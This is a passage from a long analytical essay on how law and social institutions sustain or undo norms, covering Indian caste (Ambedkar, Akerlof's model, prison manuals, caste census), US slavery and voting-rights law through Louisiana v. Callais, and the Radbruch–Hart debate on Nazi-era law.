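Mohandas Gandhi reviewed Ambedkar's address in his journal *Harijan*. He agreed that caste was harmful but held that it had nothing to do with religion. He argued that many of the texts Ambedkar quoted could not be the word of God, because real scripture had to pass the test of reason or spiritual experience. In his view, varna, properly understood, required people to earn their living by their ancestors' calling, and a scavenger's calling was equal to a Brahmin's. He added that one should judge a religion by the best people it had produced, and listed several Hindu saints.

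Ambedkar answered that it made no difference whether the texts were genuine, because most Hindus could not read them and believed what they had been told, that religion required caste. The saints had taught that people were equal in the eyes of God, which threatened nobody, and ordinary Hindus honoured saints without imitating them. On inherited callings, he pointed out that Gandhi himself came from a trading caste and had become a lawyer. Ambedkar also thought that good character could not repair the relationship between castes, just as a slave might have a better or worse master but not a good one, because being a master was itself wrong.

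Ambedkar was right that the popular understanding of a text does more to preserve a norm than the scholarly one. Gandhi's approach had a practical advantage, since Hindus could accept it without giving up their religion. However, both may have overestimated the influence of scripture. Indian Muslims, Sikhs and Christians also have castes and often marry within them. Ambedkar knew this and called caste among non-Hindus a survival without religious force. But if caste can survive among people whose scriptures do not require it, discrediting the Shastras might not be enough to end it.

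### Akerlof's model

Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, showed how a caste rule could last even if nobody believed in it. In the standard economic model of perfect competition, people end up as well off as their tastes and productive abilities allow, and an employer who ignores caste should do well by hiring good workers whom others refuse. Akerlof changed one assumption of this model by having villagers cast out both people who break the caste code and anyone who deals with them.

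In an invented village, a weaver sells cloth to all 51 other households at a profit of 2 each, or 102 in total. The weaver is short of skilled help. Hiring a skilled low-caste worker would let the weaver cut the price by 1 for every household and raise the profit on each to 3. But the code forbids buying cloth from anyone who employs a low-caste weaver. Each household's other dealings in the village, such as loans and help at harvest, are worth 20, and an outcast loses them all. Households that stop buying from the weaver can get cloth elsewhere at the old price.

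| | Weaver's profit from cloth | Change for each household |
|---|---|---|
| The weaver obeys the code | 102 | 0 |
| The weaver hires the worker and everyone keeps buying | 153 | +1 |
| The weaver hires the worker and only one household buys | 3 | −19 for the buyer, 0 for the rest |

A household gains by buying from the weaver only if its chance of becoming an outcast is below 1 in 20. If each household expects the others to enforce the code, none will buy, so the weaver does not hire the low-caste worker. The weaver, the worker and all 51 households would be better off without the code. It can persist even if none of them believes that a low-caste worker pollutes the cloth, as long as they believe the others will act as if it were true.

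The villagers could escape by breaking the rule together, but nearly all of them would have to take part. Suppose the dealings worth 20 are spread evenly over a household's 50 neighbours, at 0.4 each, and rule-breakers go on dealing with one another. Buying the cheaper cloth saves 1, so breaking the rule pays only if no more than two households keep it, which means at least 49 of the 51 must break it. If the saving were 5, 39 would be enough.

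Outsiders could also break the equilibrium. With 41 customers in a town where nobody asks about caste, the weaver would earn 123, enough to replace the 102 from the village and make up for the 20 in lost dealings. A bank that lends to outcasts or a court that enforces their contracts would also help, because expulsion would then do less harm. *Constructing Social Division to Support Cooperation* (Choy, 2015) reaches a related result with a different model. In that model, people who mix with other groups get less cooperation from their own, and better formal contracts may make the divisions disappear.

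Lost trades of this kind do occur. Hoff and Pandey describe a study of 120 north Indian villages in 1997–98 in which low-caste farmers' yields were 45% higher where low-caste rather than high-caste people owned the irrigation water. High-caste owners could presumably have made money by selling water to low-caste neighbours, but caste rules treated sharing water with them as polluting.

In the model, nobody is punished because everyone obeys, but in 2018 four high-caste boys in Gujarat beat a Dalit boy for wearing leather shoes. The model also leaves out the people who benefited from caste, including landowners who wanted cheap labour. Fear of the neighbours does not explain all of the obedience either. The economist Suanna Oh (2023) offered casual labourers in rural India jobs that included a few minutes of work associated with another caste. Many gave up large payments to avoid tasks linked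 to lower castes, even when they chose in private.

### What British rule changed

Historians disagree about how much of the modern caste system British administrators created. In *Castes of Mind* (2001), the anthropologist Nicholas Dirks argues that caste became the main way of classifying Indians only under colonial rule. Before then, people had also identified themselves by sect, village, occupation and loyalty to a king, and kings could change a group's rank. The British wanted categories that made the population easier to govern. From 1772 the East India Company's courts applied the Shastras to Hindus in disputes about marriage, inheritance and caste, relying on Brahmin scholars to interpret them. Census officials later listed castes across the country, and in 1901 the commissioner, Herbert Risley, tried to rank them by social standing. In response, caste associations petitioned for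 higher ranks.

The historian Susan Bayly (1999) gives Indians a larger role in making caste more rigid. She argues that caste was already hardening in Indian kingdoms in the eighteenth century, before the British controlled most of them. Landowners under pressure from colonial taxes then found it useful to treat more of their tenants and labourers as "unclean", which tied them to menial service.

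Other critics point out that officials counted and enforced caste long before the British did. The kingdom of Marwar, in what is now Rajasthan, recorded households by caste between 1658 and 1664. Genetic evidence suggests that endogamy is much older. Priya Moorjani and colleagues found in 2013 that India's ancestral populations mixed widely until about 1,900 years ago, when marriage between groups became rare.

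So the British did not create endogamy, but they attached consequences to their records of caste. A 1900 law in Punjab restricted purchases of farmland to castes that the government classed as agricultural, and the economist Guilhem Cassan found that many people in excluded castes then began reporting that they belonged to the favoured ones. The Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 let officials declare entire communities hereditary criminals. Colonial law also occasionally weakened caste. An 1850 Act stopped people from losing their inheritance when their caste expelled them, which removed part of the penalty on which Akerlof's equilibrium depends.

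Officials who believed they were writing down ancient custom probably hardened caste, making it more uniform and harder to escape. Nobody can say by how much, because there are no comparable figures from before the censuses.

### Reform through the state

India's constitution came into force in January 1950. Article 17 abolishes untouchability, forbids its practice "in any form" and makes it an offence to impose a disability on someone because of it. Other articles ban caste discrimination by the state. The constitution does not abolish caste itself, and nobody could have enforced a rule against marrying within one's own group. A 1949 statute had already made marriages between Hindus of different castes valid.

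The constitution also reserves seats in legislatures, a policy that dates from a dispute in 1932. Ambedkar had won British agreement to a separate electorate in which untouchables would choose their own representatives. Gandhi, then in prison, began a fast to the death against it. After four days Ambedkar gave way and accepted reserved seats, for which everyone votes but only untouchables can stand. The Scheduled Castes now have 84 of the 543 seats in the lower house of Parliament. The drafters meant the reservation to last ten years, but Parliament has renewed it every decade, most recently until 2030. The central government also sets aside 15% of its posts for the Scheduled Castes and 27% for "Other Backward Classes", mostly castes ranked between them and the high castes.

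Reserved seats seem to have achieved less than Ambedkar hoped. Jensenius (2015) compared several thousand state constituencies from 1971 to 2001. Reserved constituencies did no better than others on literacy, employment or village facilities, for the Scheduled Castes or anyone else. As Hoff and Pandey explain, legislators in these seats depend on parties that choose the candidates and on voters who mostly belong to other castes. Pande (2003), however, found that reservation increased government transfers to the groups it was meant to help. Both findings could be right, because a statewide programme would reach Dalits in every constituency, so comparing constituencies would not reveal its effect.

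In 1989 Parliament passed a stronger criminal law, the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act. It lists forms of humiliation and coercion, such as forcing someone to eat something disgusting, parading them naked, fouling their water or seizing their land. It provides for special courts and denies suspects bail before arrest. In 2015 Parliament added social and economic boycotts, so the Act now covers the shunning central to Akerlof's model, at least when the victim is a Dalit or a member of a Scheduled Tribe. Maharashtra went further in 2016 with a law that protects anyone boycotted by their own community.

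Police recorded about 57,800 crimes against members of the Scheduled Castes in 2023. This figure does not establish whether violence is increasing, because victims report more crimes when they trust the law more. Courts convicted the accused in only about a third of the cases they decided under the 1989 Act in 2022.

### Untouchability and marriage after abolition

More than sixty years after Article 17, many households admitted to practising untouchability. The India Human Development Survey of 2011–12 interviewed people in about 42,000 households. According to Hoff and Pandey, 43% of Brahmins reported that someone in their household practised it. The true share was probably higher, since the question concerned an unlawful practice. A four-year study of 1,589 villages in Gujarat, published in 2010, found that Dalits could not touch water pots or utensils belonging to others in more than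 97% of the villages.

Marriage has changed even less. About 95% of Indian marriages are within a caste. Using the same national survey, the economist Tridip Ray and colleagues found no upward trend in marriages between castes over four decades. When the Pew Research Center surveyed nearly 30,000 adults in 2019 and 2020, 64% said it was very important to stop women in their community from marrying into other castes, and 62% said the same about men.

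Families usually give up little by marrying within their caste. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied families who placed marriage advertisements in a Bengali newspaper. The families would have accepted a much less educated match to stay within the caste, but they rarely had to, because each large caste contained plenty of educated candidates. Industrial growth therefore puts little pressure on this norm, whereas it did put pressure on South Africa's pass laws, which kept workers from better-paid jobs.

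Members of a jati also lend to one another, support each other through bad harvests and pass on news of jobs. Ideas for India's *The persistence of caste in India* (2012) offers an economic explanation of this kind for caste's survival and argues that development may dismantle caste more effectively than social engineering. The link between caste and occupation has weakened somewhat. Cassan, Keniston and Kleineberg, in *A Division of Laborers*, find that workers are still over-represented in their caste's traditional trade, but by 2011 only 17% of men and 8% of women worked in such trades.

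Caste job networks can also hold people back. English-language schooling became much more valuable in Mumbai after India opened its economy in 1991. During the 1990s the share of working-class girls in English-language schools rose from 13% to 40%, while the share of boys rose only from 20% to 35%. Boys could get manual jobs through caste networks that depended on members staying, while girls had no such networks to lose. Development evidently weakened the link between caste and work sooner than the link between caste and marriage.

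### Caste in the prison manuals

The state's own institutions were also slow to follow the constitution. In December 2020 the journalist Sukanya Shantha reported in the Indian news site *The Wire* that prisons in several states still assigned work by caste. A former prisoner told her that staff at a jail in Rajasthan had asked his caste when he arrived and then made him do cleaning work. Rajasthan changed its rules after its High Court took up the report. Other states kept theirs, and in 2023 Shantha petitioned the Supreme Court.

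The rules she challenged were explicit. West Bengal's jail code called for cooks of a "suitable caste" and for sweepers from named castes that traditionally did such work. In Uttar Pradesh, prisoners serving sentences without hard labour did not have to do "degrading or menial" work unless they belonged to a community accustomed to it. Other provisions treated members of "wandering" or "criminal" tribes as likely to escape or reoffend, although Parliament had repealed the Criminal Tribes Act in 1952. At Palayamkottai in Tamil Nadu, officials housed three castes separately, and the Madras High Court had accepted their explanation that this prevented fights.

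On 3 October 2024, in *Sukanya Shantha v. Union of India*, three judges led by Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud struck these rules down. They held that assigning cleaning to some castes and cooking to others was a form of untouchability under Article 17, and that it violated the rights to equality and dignity and the ban on forced labour. They reasoned that no community was born to do degrading work, and that the idea that some work was fit only for certain communities was part of the caste system. They also rejected the argument about prison fights, because officials had to keep order without separating people by caste.

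The judges gave every state three months to revise its prison manual and told the central government to correct its model rules, which it did that December. They also ordered prisons to delete the caste column from their inmate registers, and opened a continuing case to check that the states complied.

Article 13 of the constitution voids any law that conflicts with fundamental rights, including laws older than 1950. The older rules had therefore lost their legal force 74 years before the judgment. But wardens work from a manual, and somebody had to notice the conflict and take it to court, which the prisoners who did the cleaning were poorly placed to do. Officials also put caste rules into new documents after the constitution forbade them, in West Bengal's code of 1967 and the Uttar Pradesh manual of 2022. They may have copied the old text without agreeing with it or even reading it closely.

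### Counting caste

The judges removed caste from prison registers while pressure was growing to restore a full count of castes to the census. India last published such a count in 1931. Since independence, the census has counted the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes but not other castes. In a separate national survey in 2011, respondents were asked their caste and gave about 4.6 million different names for castes, clans and surnames, compared with 4,147 castes in the 1931 census. The government judged the caste results unusable and never released them.

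Bihar published its own caste count in 2023, in which backward classes made up 63% of the population and castes with no caste-based reservation about 16%. The state legislature soon raised caste quotas from 50% to 65% of public jobs and college places, but the Patna High Court struck down the increase in 2024. In April 2025 the central government, which had long resisted a national count, agreed to one. The official timetable puts the caste question in the second stage of the census, in February 2027 for most of the country, so there are no national totals yet.

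Supporters of a caste count argue that nobody can correct an inequality that the state refuses to measure. Reservation for the backward classes still rests on population estimates from 1931. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that states may divide the Scheduled Caste quota among smaller groups so that the better-off castes do not take most of it. States need figures to do that fairly. High castes can also hold far more than their share of good jobs, and without a count nobody can say exactly how much more.

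Opponents of a caste census fear a repeat of 1901, with castes competing over rank and numbers and politicians appealing to voters by caste. Bihar's rush to raise its quotas suggests the worry is realistic. Drawing attention to caste may also harm people. In experiments in Uttar Pradesh, Hoff and Pandey found that low-caste participants had more difficulty learning to solve mazes when the researchers made caste salient. But the researchers announced caste to a classroom, while a census taker can record it confidentially. South Africa's register did its damage because officials used each person's entry to decide where that person could live. The closer Indian equivalent is the caste certificate, which the state already issues and which people must show to claim a reserved post.

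Indian governments have not counted most castes since 1931, which provides a rough test of whether caste fades when the state stops counting it. The test is imperfect because the state kept using broader caste categories for quotas. The 2011–12 survey found that about one marriage in twenty crossed caste lines, six decades after untouchability became unlawful and eight decades after most castes were last counted. Parents looking for a son-in-law can identify families of their own caste without a register, and neither Article 17 nor the atrocities law affects whom they choose.

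## Slavery, segregation and civil rights in United States law

Families could preserve caste through marriage regardless of the law. Slavery in the United States depended more on courts and legislatures, because someone had to enforce one person's ownership of another. The same kinds of institutions later upheld segregation, and then the rights of the people whom slavery and segregation had harmed. These periods are useful to compare because the norm changed while the country and the legal forms stayed roughly the same.

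### How Virginia made slavery hereditary

Under English common law, children took their father's status. Elizabeth Key, the daughter of an enslaved woman and an English planter, sued for her freedom in Virginia, arguing from this rule and from her baptism as a Christian. She won in 1656. The colony's assembly later ruled out both arguments by law. In 1662 it declared that children would be "bond or free only according to the condition of the mother", in an act reproduced in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother* (2020). In 1667 it added that baptism did not free a slave.

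Under the 1662 act, a man who fathered a child by a woman he owned also owned the child. Slaveholders could therefore gain slaves without buying them. As with apartheid's register, courts could apply the rule without judging it, because they needed to know only the mother's status.

Virginia's lawmakers treated slavery as a fact before they defined who was a slave. A 1661 law, included in Cal State Long Beach's *Virginia Slave and Indenture Laws*, punished English servants who ran away with Africans "incapable" of making up the lost time through longer service. These Africans presumably already served for life, so the English servants had to serve the extra time for them. In 1705 the assembly gathered the rules into a code, which treated slaves as real estate for inheritance and excused owners who killed a slave during punishment. From 1723 owners could free their slaves only for service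 that the governor and council considered meritorious. Until Virginia relaxed this rule in 1782, owners who decided that slavery was wrong had no general right to free their slaves.

### Slavery in the Constitution

The Constitution of 1787 protected slavery without using the word. It counted three-fifths of the slaves when allocating seats in the House of Representatives, which gave the slave states more power in Congress and in presidential elections. Its fugitive clause required the return of anyone "held to Service or Labour" who escaped to another state. An 1850 statute barred alleged fugitives from testifying and paid the federal commissioners who heard these cases ten dollars for sending a person back but only five for a release.

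The rules for amending the Constitution protected slavery too. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The fifteen slave states of 1860 could have blocked one even in today's union of fifty, because 38 states must ratify and only 35 would remain. In March 1861 Congress proposed an amendment that would have permanently barred it from abolishing slavery in the states. A few states ratified the amendment before the Civil War made it irrelevant.

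Precedent, the practice of following earlier decisions, protected slavery less consistently. Dred Scott was an enslaved man whose owner had taken him to live in Illinois and the Wisconsin Territory, where slavery was illegal. Missouri's courts had freed people in this position for decades, and a jury freed Scott in 1850. Two years later the state's supreme court abandoned its precedent, citing the growing hostility to slavery elsewhere in the country. Scott then sued in federal court, and in 1857 the US Supreme Court ruled against him, seven to two. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that Black Americans could not be citizens. He also held that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories, because the Fifth Amendment protected slaveholders' property.

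### Abolition and its exception

Congress proposed the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, in January 1865, and the required 27 states had ratified it by December. The amendment procedure had not changed, but the Confederate states had given up their seats in Congress and then lost the war. Eight of the 27 were former Confederate states with governments re-formed under Union authority.

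The amendment allows involuntary servitude "as a punishment for crime". Its drafters took this exception from a 1787 ordinance that banned slavery in the territory north of the Ohio River. Southern legislatures soon used the exception. Under Mississippi's vagrancy law of 1865, Black adults without proof of employment faced fines, and sheriffs hired out those who could not pay. States also leased convicts to mines, railways and plantations. In 1898 leasing supplied nearly three-quarters of Alabama's state revenue. A company that leased convicts had less reason than a slaveholder to keep them alive, because the state could replace anyone who died.

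Alabama ended convict leasing in 1928, but the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for punishment of crime is still in the Constitution. Since 2018, voters in several states have removed similar wording from their state constitutions, but California's voters rejected a ban on forced prison labour in 2024.

### Plessy and the segregation statutes

The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 guaranteed equal protection of the laws, and the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 banned racial discrimination in voting. Congress outlawed discrimination in inns, trains and theatres in 1875. The Supreme Court struck down that law in 1883, reasoning that the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states, not private businesses.

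In 1890 Louisiana required railways to provide "equal but separate" carriages. Homer Plessy, who had one Black great-grandparent, sat in a whites-only carriage to test the law. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) by seven votes to one. The majority relied partly on an 1849 Massachusetts decision in favour of segregated schools, even though it predated the Fourteenth Amendment. Southern legislatures went on to segregate hospitals, parks and cemeteries.

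They also took away most Black citizens' votes with poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that usually did not mention race. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The Fifteenth Amendment was in force the whole time, because its entrenchment protected it from repeal, but it could still be ignored.

### Brown and the Civil Rights Act

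In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) the Supreme Court unanimously held that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Ten years later, only about 1% of Black pupils in the former Confederacy attended school with white pupils, but about 91% did by the 1972–73 school year. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg attributes most of this change to Congress and federal officials, who could withhold money from segregated schools under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The timing supports him, although the Supreme Court also became stricter with school boards after 1968, and *Brown* may have made the Act easier to pass.

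The Act also banned discrimination in employment and in businesses such as hotels and restaurants. Southern senators tried to stop it by prolonging the debate, a tactic they had used for decades against bills to punish lynching. Ending the debate required 67 votes, and supporters got 71. The Supreme Court then upheld the rules for hotels under Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, so it could leave the 1883 precedent in place.

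### Preclearance

Lawsuits had done little to restore Black voting rights, because officials could replace an unlawful rule with a new one and make voters sue again. After police attacked civil rights marchers in Selma, Alabama, in March 1965, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act. Section 2 banned racial discrimination in voting nationwide. The Act also suspended literacy tests and similar tests in places that had used them and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in the 1964 election. Those places needed federal approval, or "preclearance", for any change to voting rules.

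A covered county that wanted to move a polling place first had to get approval from the Justice Department or the federal district court in Washington by showing that the change would not discriminate. Preclearance therefore controlled which new rules could take effect, whereas an ordinary lawsuit challenges a rule that is already hurting people. Preclearance stopped thousands of discriminatory policies between 1965 and 2013, according to the University at Buffalo's *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* (2025), by the political scientists Kevin Morris and Michael Miller.

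Black registration rose quickly:

| State | Before the Act | 1967 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 7% | 60% | 76% |
| Alabama | 19% | 52% | 73% |
| Georgia | 27% | 53% | 64% |
| Louisiana | 32% | 59% | 71% |
| South Carolina | 37% | 51% | 71% |
| Virginia | 38% | 56% | 57% |

The figures for the 1960s come from the US Commission on Civil Rights and those for 2004 from census surveys, so they are not exactly comparable. Preclearance probably contributed little to the jump by 1967, which followed the suspension of the tests, the arrival of federal registrars and large registration drives. It mainly stopped officials from reversing the gains.

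### Shelby County and Callais

Congress renewed preclearance four times. The last renewal, in 2006, was for 25 years and passed the Senate 98 to 0, but Congress kept a coverage formula based on elections in 1964, 1968 and 1972. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula by five to four. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that Black turnout and registration in the covered places had come close to white rates (Votebeat, 2024). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that ending preclearance because it had worked was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. Preclearance remains in the statute, but without a formula it applies almost nowhere. Within hours of the ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that had failed preclearance the year before.

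Morris and Miller used nearly a billion voter records to compare formerly covered counties with similar counties elsewhere. NPR (2024) reported that from 2012 to 2022 the turnout gap between white and Black voters grew by 11 percentage points in the formerly covered counties and 6 points in the others. The gap between white and all nonwhite voters grew by 9 points in the formerly covered counties and 5 points in the others. If the gaps would otherwise have grown equally in both groups of counties, the ruling added 5 points to the first gap and 4 points to the second. The effect was largest where the Justice Department had blocked a change, as one would expect if preclearance had been restraining those places.

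Komisarchik and White (2025) also compared affected and unaffected places but found little change in the gap between Black and white voting. Participation was stable or perhaps rose in the places that preclearance had covered. Campaigns may have offset some new restrictions by working harder to get people to vote. A ruling that made voting harder probably did some harm, but its effect on turnout is uncertain. Turnout also cannot measure the harm from a new district map that leaves everyone able to vote but gives some votes less influence.

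Section 2 became the main protection against such maps. Congress had amended it in 1982 so that voters could win by showing a discriminatory result, without proving that officials intended it. Louisiana has six House seats, and about a third of its people are Black. After a federal court rejected a map with one majority-Black district, the state drew a second in 2024.

On 29 April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court struck down the new map by six votes to three. The majority held that Section 2 had not required the second district, so complying with it could not justify using race to draw the map, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) explains. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026) says the decision stopped short of gutting Section 2, while NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's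 House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) says it "all but guts" the Act. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* argues that the Court reduced the 1982 amendment to a ban on intentional discrimination. That would make cases much harder to win, because officials rarely admit to a racial motive.

The ruling has already undone a court victory that Black voters in Mississippi won over the state's supreme court districts, according to *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026). That victory was supposed to lead to special elections. The ruling may also reduce turnout, since the Brennan Center found that new majority-Black districts resulting from Section 2 cases increased participation among Black registered voters in 2024.

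In *How a Supreme Court Voting Rights Ruling Echoes the End of Reconstruction*, Russell (2026) reports that the historian Gregory Downs sees a resemblance between the ruling and the end of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when the federal government protected Black voters in the South. In both periods the Court narrowed protections that stayed on the books, though the earlier losses were far greater. Today's justices also disagree about what equality requires, and evidence about how institutions preserve norms cannot settle that disagreement. The majority thinks states should rarely sort voters by race, while the dissenters think the law should stop states from weakening minority votes.

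### Slavery's legacy in white attitudes

Slavery may also have had a lasting effect on white Southerners' opinions. *The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) compared the share of each Southern county's population that was enslaved in 1860 with survey answers from more than 40,000 white residents between 2006 and 2011. It compared counties within the same state and adjusted for conditions in 1860 such as population, farm size and railway access.

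Where the enslaved share of the population had been 20 percentage points higher, the share of white people who identified as Democrats was 2.3 points lower, and the share who supported affirmative action was 3 points lower. Average racial resentment was 0.08 points higher on a five-point scale. In an older and much smaller survey, white people's preference for their own race was 7 points higher on a 100-point scale of warmth. The differences other than the one in warmth are small, and party identification is an imperfect measure of racial attitudes.

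Counties with more slaves may have differed in other ways, so Acharya and colleagues also estimated slavery's effects using the land's suitability for cotton, which strongly influenced where planters held slaves. This method roughly doubled the estimated effect on party membership. It assumes that cotton land affects modern attitudes only through slavery. They found little sign of the same pattern outside the South, which supports that assumption.

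They argue that emancipation threatened planters' cheap labour and political control, so planters encouraged violence and racist norms, and parents passed those norms on to their children. Lynchings were more common where slavery had been. The legacy was weaker where tractors replaced farm workers early. In counties where tractors did not spread in the 1930s, a 10-point higher enslaved share of the population was associated with a 1.8-point lower share of whites who were Democrats, compared with only 0.2 points where tractors spread fast. As in the Hanseatic cities, prejudice seems to have faded where it stopped being profitable.

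Critics have challenged both the history and the statistics. Acharya and colleagues argue that attitudes in the two kinds of county diverged after the war. Part of their evidence is that slaveholding did not predict how counties voted in two state elections about slavery in 1851. Bateman and Schickler (2023) dispute this in *Deeper Roots*. They argue in Broadstreet that loyalty to the old parties hid the differences between counties in 1851, and that legislators from areas with more slaves had already supported harsher restrictions on free Black people before the war. They still think slavery shaped white attitudes, but doubt that Acharya and colleagues' study can separate the effects of emancipation from those of the preceding two centuries.

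Conley and Kelly tested the result with a method that accounts more fully for similarities between neighbouring counties. The probability of finding such a strong link by chance if slavery had no effect rose from about 1% to 20%. They stress that this does not disprove the effect, because the data may be too imprecise to detect it. The legacy is plausible, but its size and timing are uncertain.

### Slavery and civil rights compared

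Several features of American law have served both sides:

| Feature | Slavery or segregation | Civil rights |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment rules | Slave states could block abolition | Thirteen states can block repeal of the Thirteenth, Fourteenth or Fifteenth Amendment |
| Precedent | *Plessy* supported segregation for 58 years | *Brown* has stood since 1954 |
| Federal power over states | Officials returned people who had escaped to free states | Officials blocked discriminatory voting rules |
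| Money | Commissioners earned more for returning a fugitive | Segregated schools could lose federal funds |
| Status at birth | A slave's child was a slave | The Fourteenth Amendment made almost everyone born in the country a citizen |

Slavery also had a protection that civil rights law lacks, because it silenced the people it harmed. Slaves could not vote, and courts in the slave states generally did not let them testify against white people. Many of these states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, and several punished people who distributed antislavery writing. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to discuss petitions against slavery. Segregationists later did something similar by keeping Black citizens from voting. The civil rights laws left their opponents free to vote, campaign and sue, and both *Shelby County* and *Callais* began with lawsuits against the protections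 in those laws.

Preclearance also had an expiry date, so Congress had to keep justifying it. The Supreme Court struck down the formula because Congress had relied on old evidence. Virginia's assembly never had to renew the 1662 act or show that conditions still required it. Requiring regular reviews only for reforms would make good norms easier to remove than bad ones.

Civil rights laws had their own advantage because they could help one group without doing comparable harm to another. When Black registration in Mississippi rose after 1965, white registration rose too, from about 70% to 92%. Many white people resented the change, but they could still vote. Slavery, by contrast, gave about four million people a reason to escape or rebel, and slaveholders needed patrols and federal help to hold them.

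These differences have opposing effects, and we cannot determine from American history which matters more. Slavery lasted about two centuries after the 1662 act, while preclearance lasted 48 years, but cotton profits, a civil war and changes in the Supreme Court's membership also affected how long they lasted. The two cases are not independent either, because Congress wrote the civil rights laws in response to slavery and segregation. The comparison does establish that statutes, precedents and entrenched clauses can protect either kind of norm, which is all that premise 1 requires.

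An entrenched clause can also become useful again after decades of neglect. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 under its power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which Southern officials had evaded for most of a century. If opponents had been able to repeal the amendment in 1900, Congress would have had a much weaker legal basis for the Act. The Thirteenth Amendment's exception for convicted criminals has survived under the same rules for amending the Constitution, and prisons can still use it to make people work.

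## Whether legal form resists evil content

In the United States, statutes and precedents protected slavery and later civil rights. Some legal philosophers nevertheless think that law tends to favour good norms, because a government will find it hard to carry out serious evil through public, general and stable rules. If they are right, premise 1 needs a large exception, since law, one of the strongest means of preserving norms, would work badly for the worst norms. The debate grew out of the question of how German courts after 1945 should treat Nazi law.

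### Obeying a rule because it is law

Most reasons for doing something depend on what the action is. A smoker should stop because smoking causes cancer, and would have less reason to stop if it did not. In *Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons* (1982), H. L. A. Hart argued that commands are meant to give reasons that do not depend on the action. An officer may order soldiers to march, dig or keep silent, and intends each order to be a reason for doing what it requires. Hart called such reasons "content-independent", and also "peremptory", because the officer wants the soldiers to stop debating what to do.

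A judge applies a 20% tax rate because Parliament enacted it, without working out whether 25% would be fairer. This saves effort, but it also helps unjust norms stay in force, as it did when South African clerks applied the pass laws.

Philosophers disagree about whether the fact that something is law is enough, alone, to give anyone a reason to do it. Philosophical anarchists doubt it, since a responsible person would consider the act itself. Flanigan (2020), in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, argues that people do have such reasons and that these sometimes amount to an obligation. Whether an encoded norm survives depends little on who is right, because officials need only believe that they should apply the law.

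### Radbruch's formula

Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher and former justice minister whom the Nazis had dismissed from his university chair, thought this attitude had helped them. In *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946), he argued that the maxim "a law is a law" had left German lawyers defenceless against criminal statutes. He blamed legal positivism, the view that a rule can be valid law whatever its moral merits.

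Radbruch did not want judges to ignore every law they thought unjust. Any statute creates some legal certainty, and he regarded certainty as part of justice. His formula has two parts:

- **Intolerable injustice:** an enacted statute takes precedence even when it is unjust, unless its conflict with justice reaches an "intolerable degree". It must then give way.
- **Betrayal of equality:** if the legislators did not even attempt justice and deliberately betrayed equality, the statute is not law at all.

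The first part depends on how unjust the statute is, and Radbruch admitted that he could not draw a sharper line. The second part depends on what the lawmakers were trying to do. He thought the second part covered the Nazi statutes that treated people as subhuman. To limit the danger to legal certainty, he wanted only higher courts or legislatures to set statutes aside.

One of Radbruch's examples is Puttfarken, a justice department clerk who reported a merchant, Göttig, for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer. A court sentenced Göttig to death, and the authorities executed him. After the war a Thuringian court gave Puttfarken a life sentence as an accomplice to murder, which implied that the judges were murderers. Radbruch doubted whether judges who had learned to recognise only enacted law could have intended to pervert the law, so the training that made them useful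 to the regime might also excuse them.

German courts have since used the formula. In 1968 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a 1941 decree stripping Jewish emigrants of their citizenship was void from the start. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice drew on the formula and on human rights treaties when it upheld the convictions of two East German border guards who had shot a man at the Berlin Wall.

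Radbruch's formula does little to refute premise 1, even if he was right about what counts as law. Officials had enforced the 1941 decree, and a judgment 27 years later did not change that. A court could use the formula to stop an evil statute while a regime was still in power, but only if its judges defied the government and the police obeyed the court.

### The informer case

Hart and the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued about a similar case in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. In 1944 a German soldier home for a day criticised Hitler to his wife and said he regretted that the July assassination attempt had failed. She wanted to be rid of him, so she reported him to the local Nazi leader. A military court sentenced him to death, but the army sent him back to the front instead. After the war, prosecutors charged her under the criminal code of 1871 with unlawfully depriving him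 of his liberty. She argued that he had broken the law.

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, believed that a German court had convicted a woman by declaring a Nazi statute void. He thought this hid a hard choice between letting her go unpunished and punishing her under a new retroactive law. Hart preferred the retroactive law because it would openly sacrifice the principle against retroactive punishment. He also thought people should criticise evil laws in the plainest terms, by saying that "laws may be law but too evil to be obeyed", because many would reject the claim that an enacted statute was not law, and the argument would then turn to the meaning of a word.

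Hart also found Radbruch's history naive. Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, the English reformers who had insisted on separating law from morality, thought people had a duty to resist sufficiently wicked laws, so something else must explain why German lawyers gave in. Hart suggested that Radbruch still gave legal validity too much importance, as though it settled whether anyone ought to obey.

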